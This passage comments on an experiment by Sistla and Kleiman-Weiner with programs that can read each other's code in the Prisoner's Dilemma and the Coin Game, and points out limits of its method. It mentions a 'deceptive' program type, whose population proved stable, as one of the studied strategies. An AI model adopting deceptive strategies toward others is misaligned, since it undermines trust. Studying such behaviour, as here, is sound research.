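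The programs used the opponent's code most at the first meeting, then relied increasingly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without anyone reading code, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the cooperation came from transparency. A one-shot game would separate the effect of transparency from that of repetition.

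Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to simulate a population of the three types. In the Coin Game, the purely selfish type took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative copies was stable, and so was one of only deceptive copies. They call these results approximate program equilibria. But the simulation compares only three sets of instructions, so a program that none of the copies wrote could still do better against all of them.
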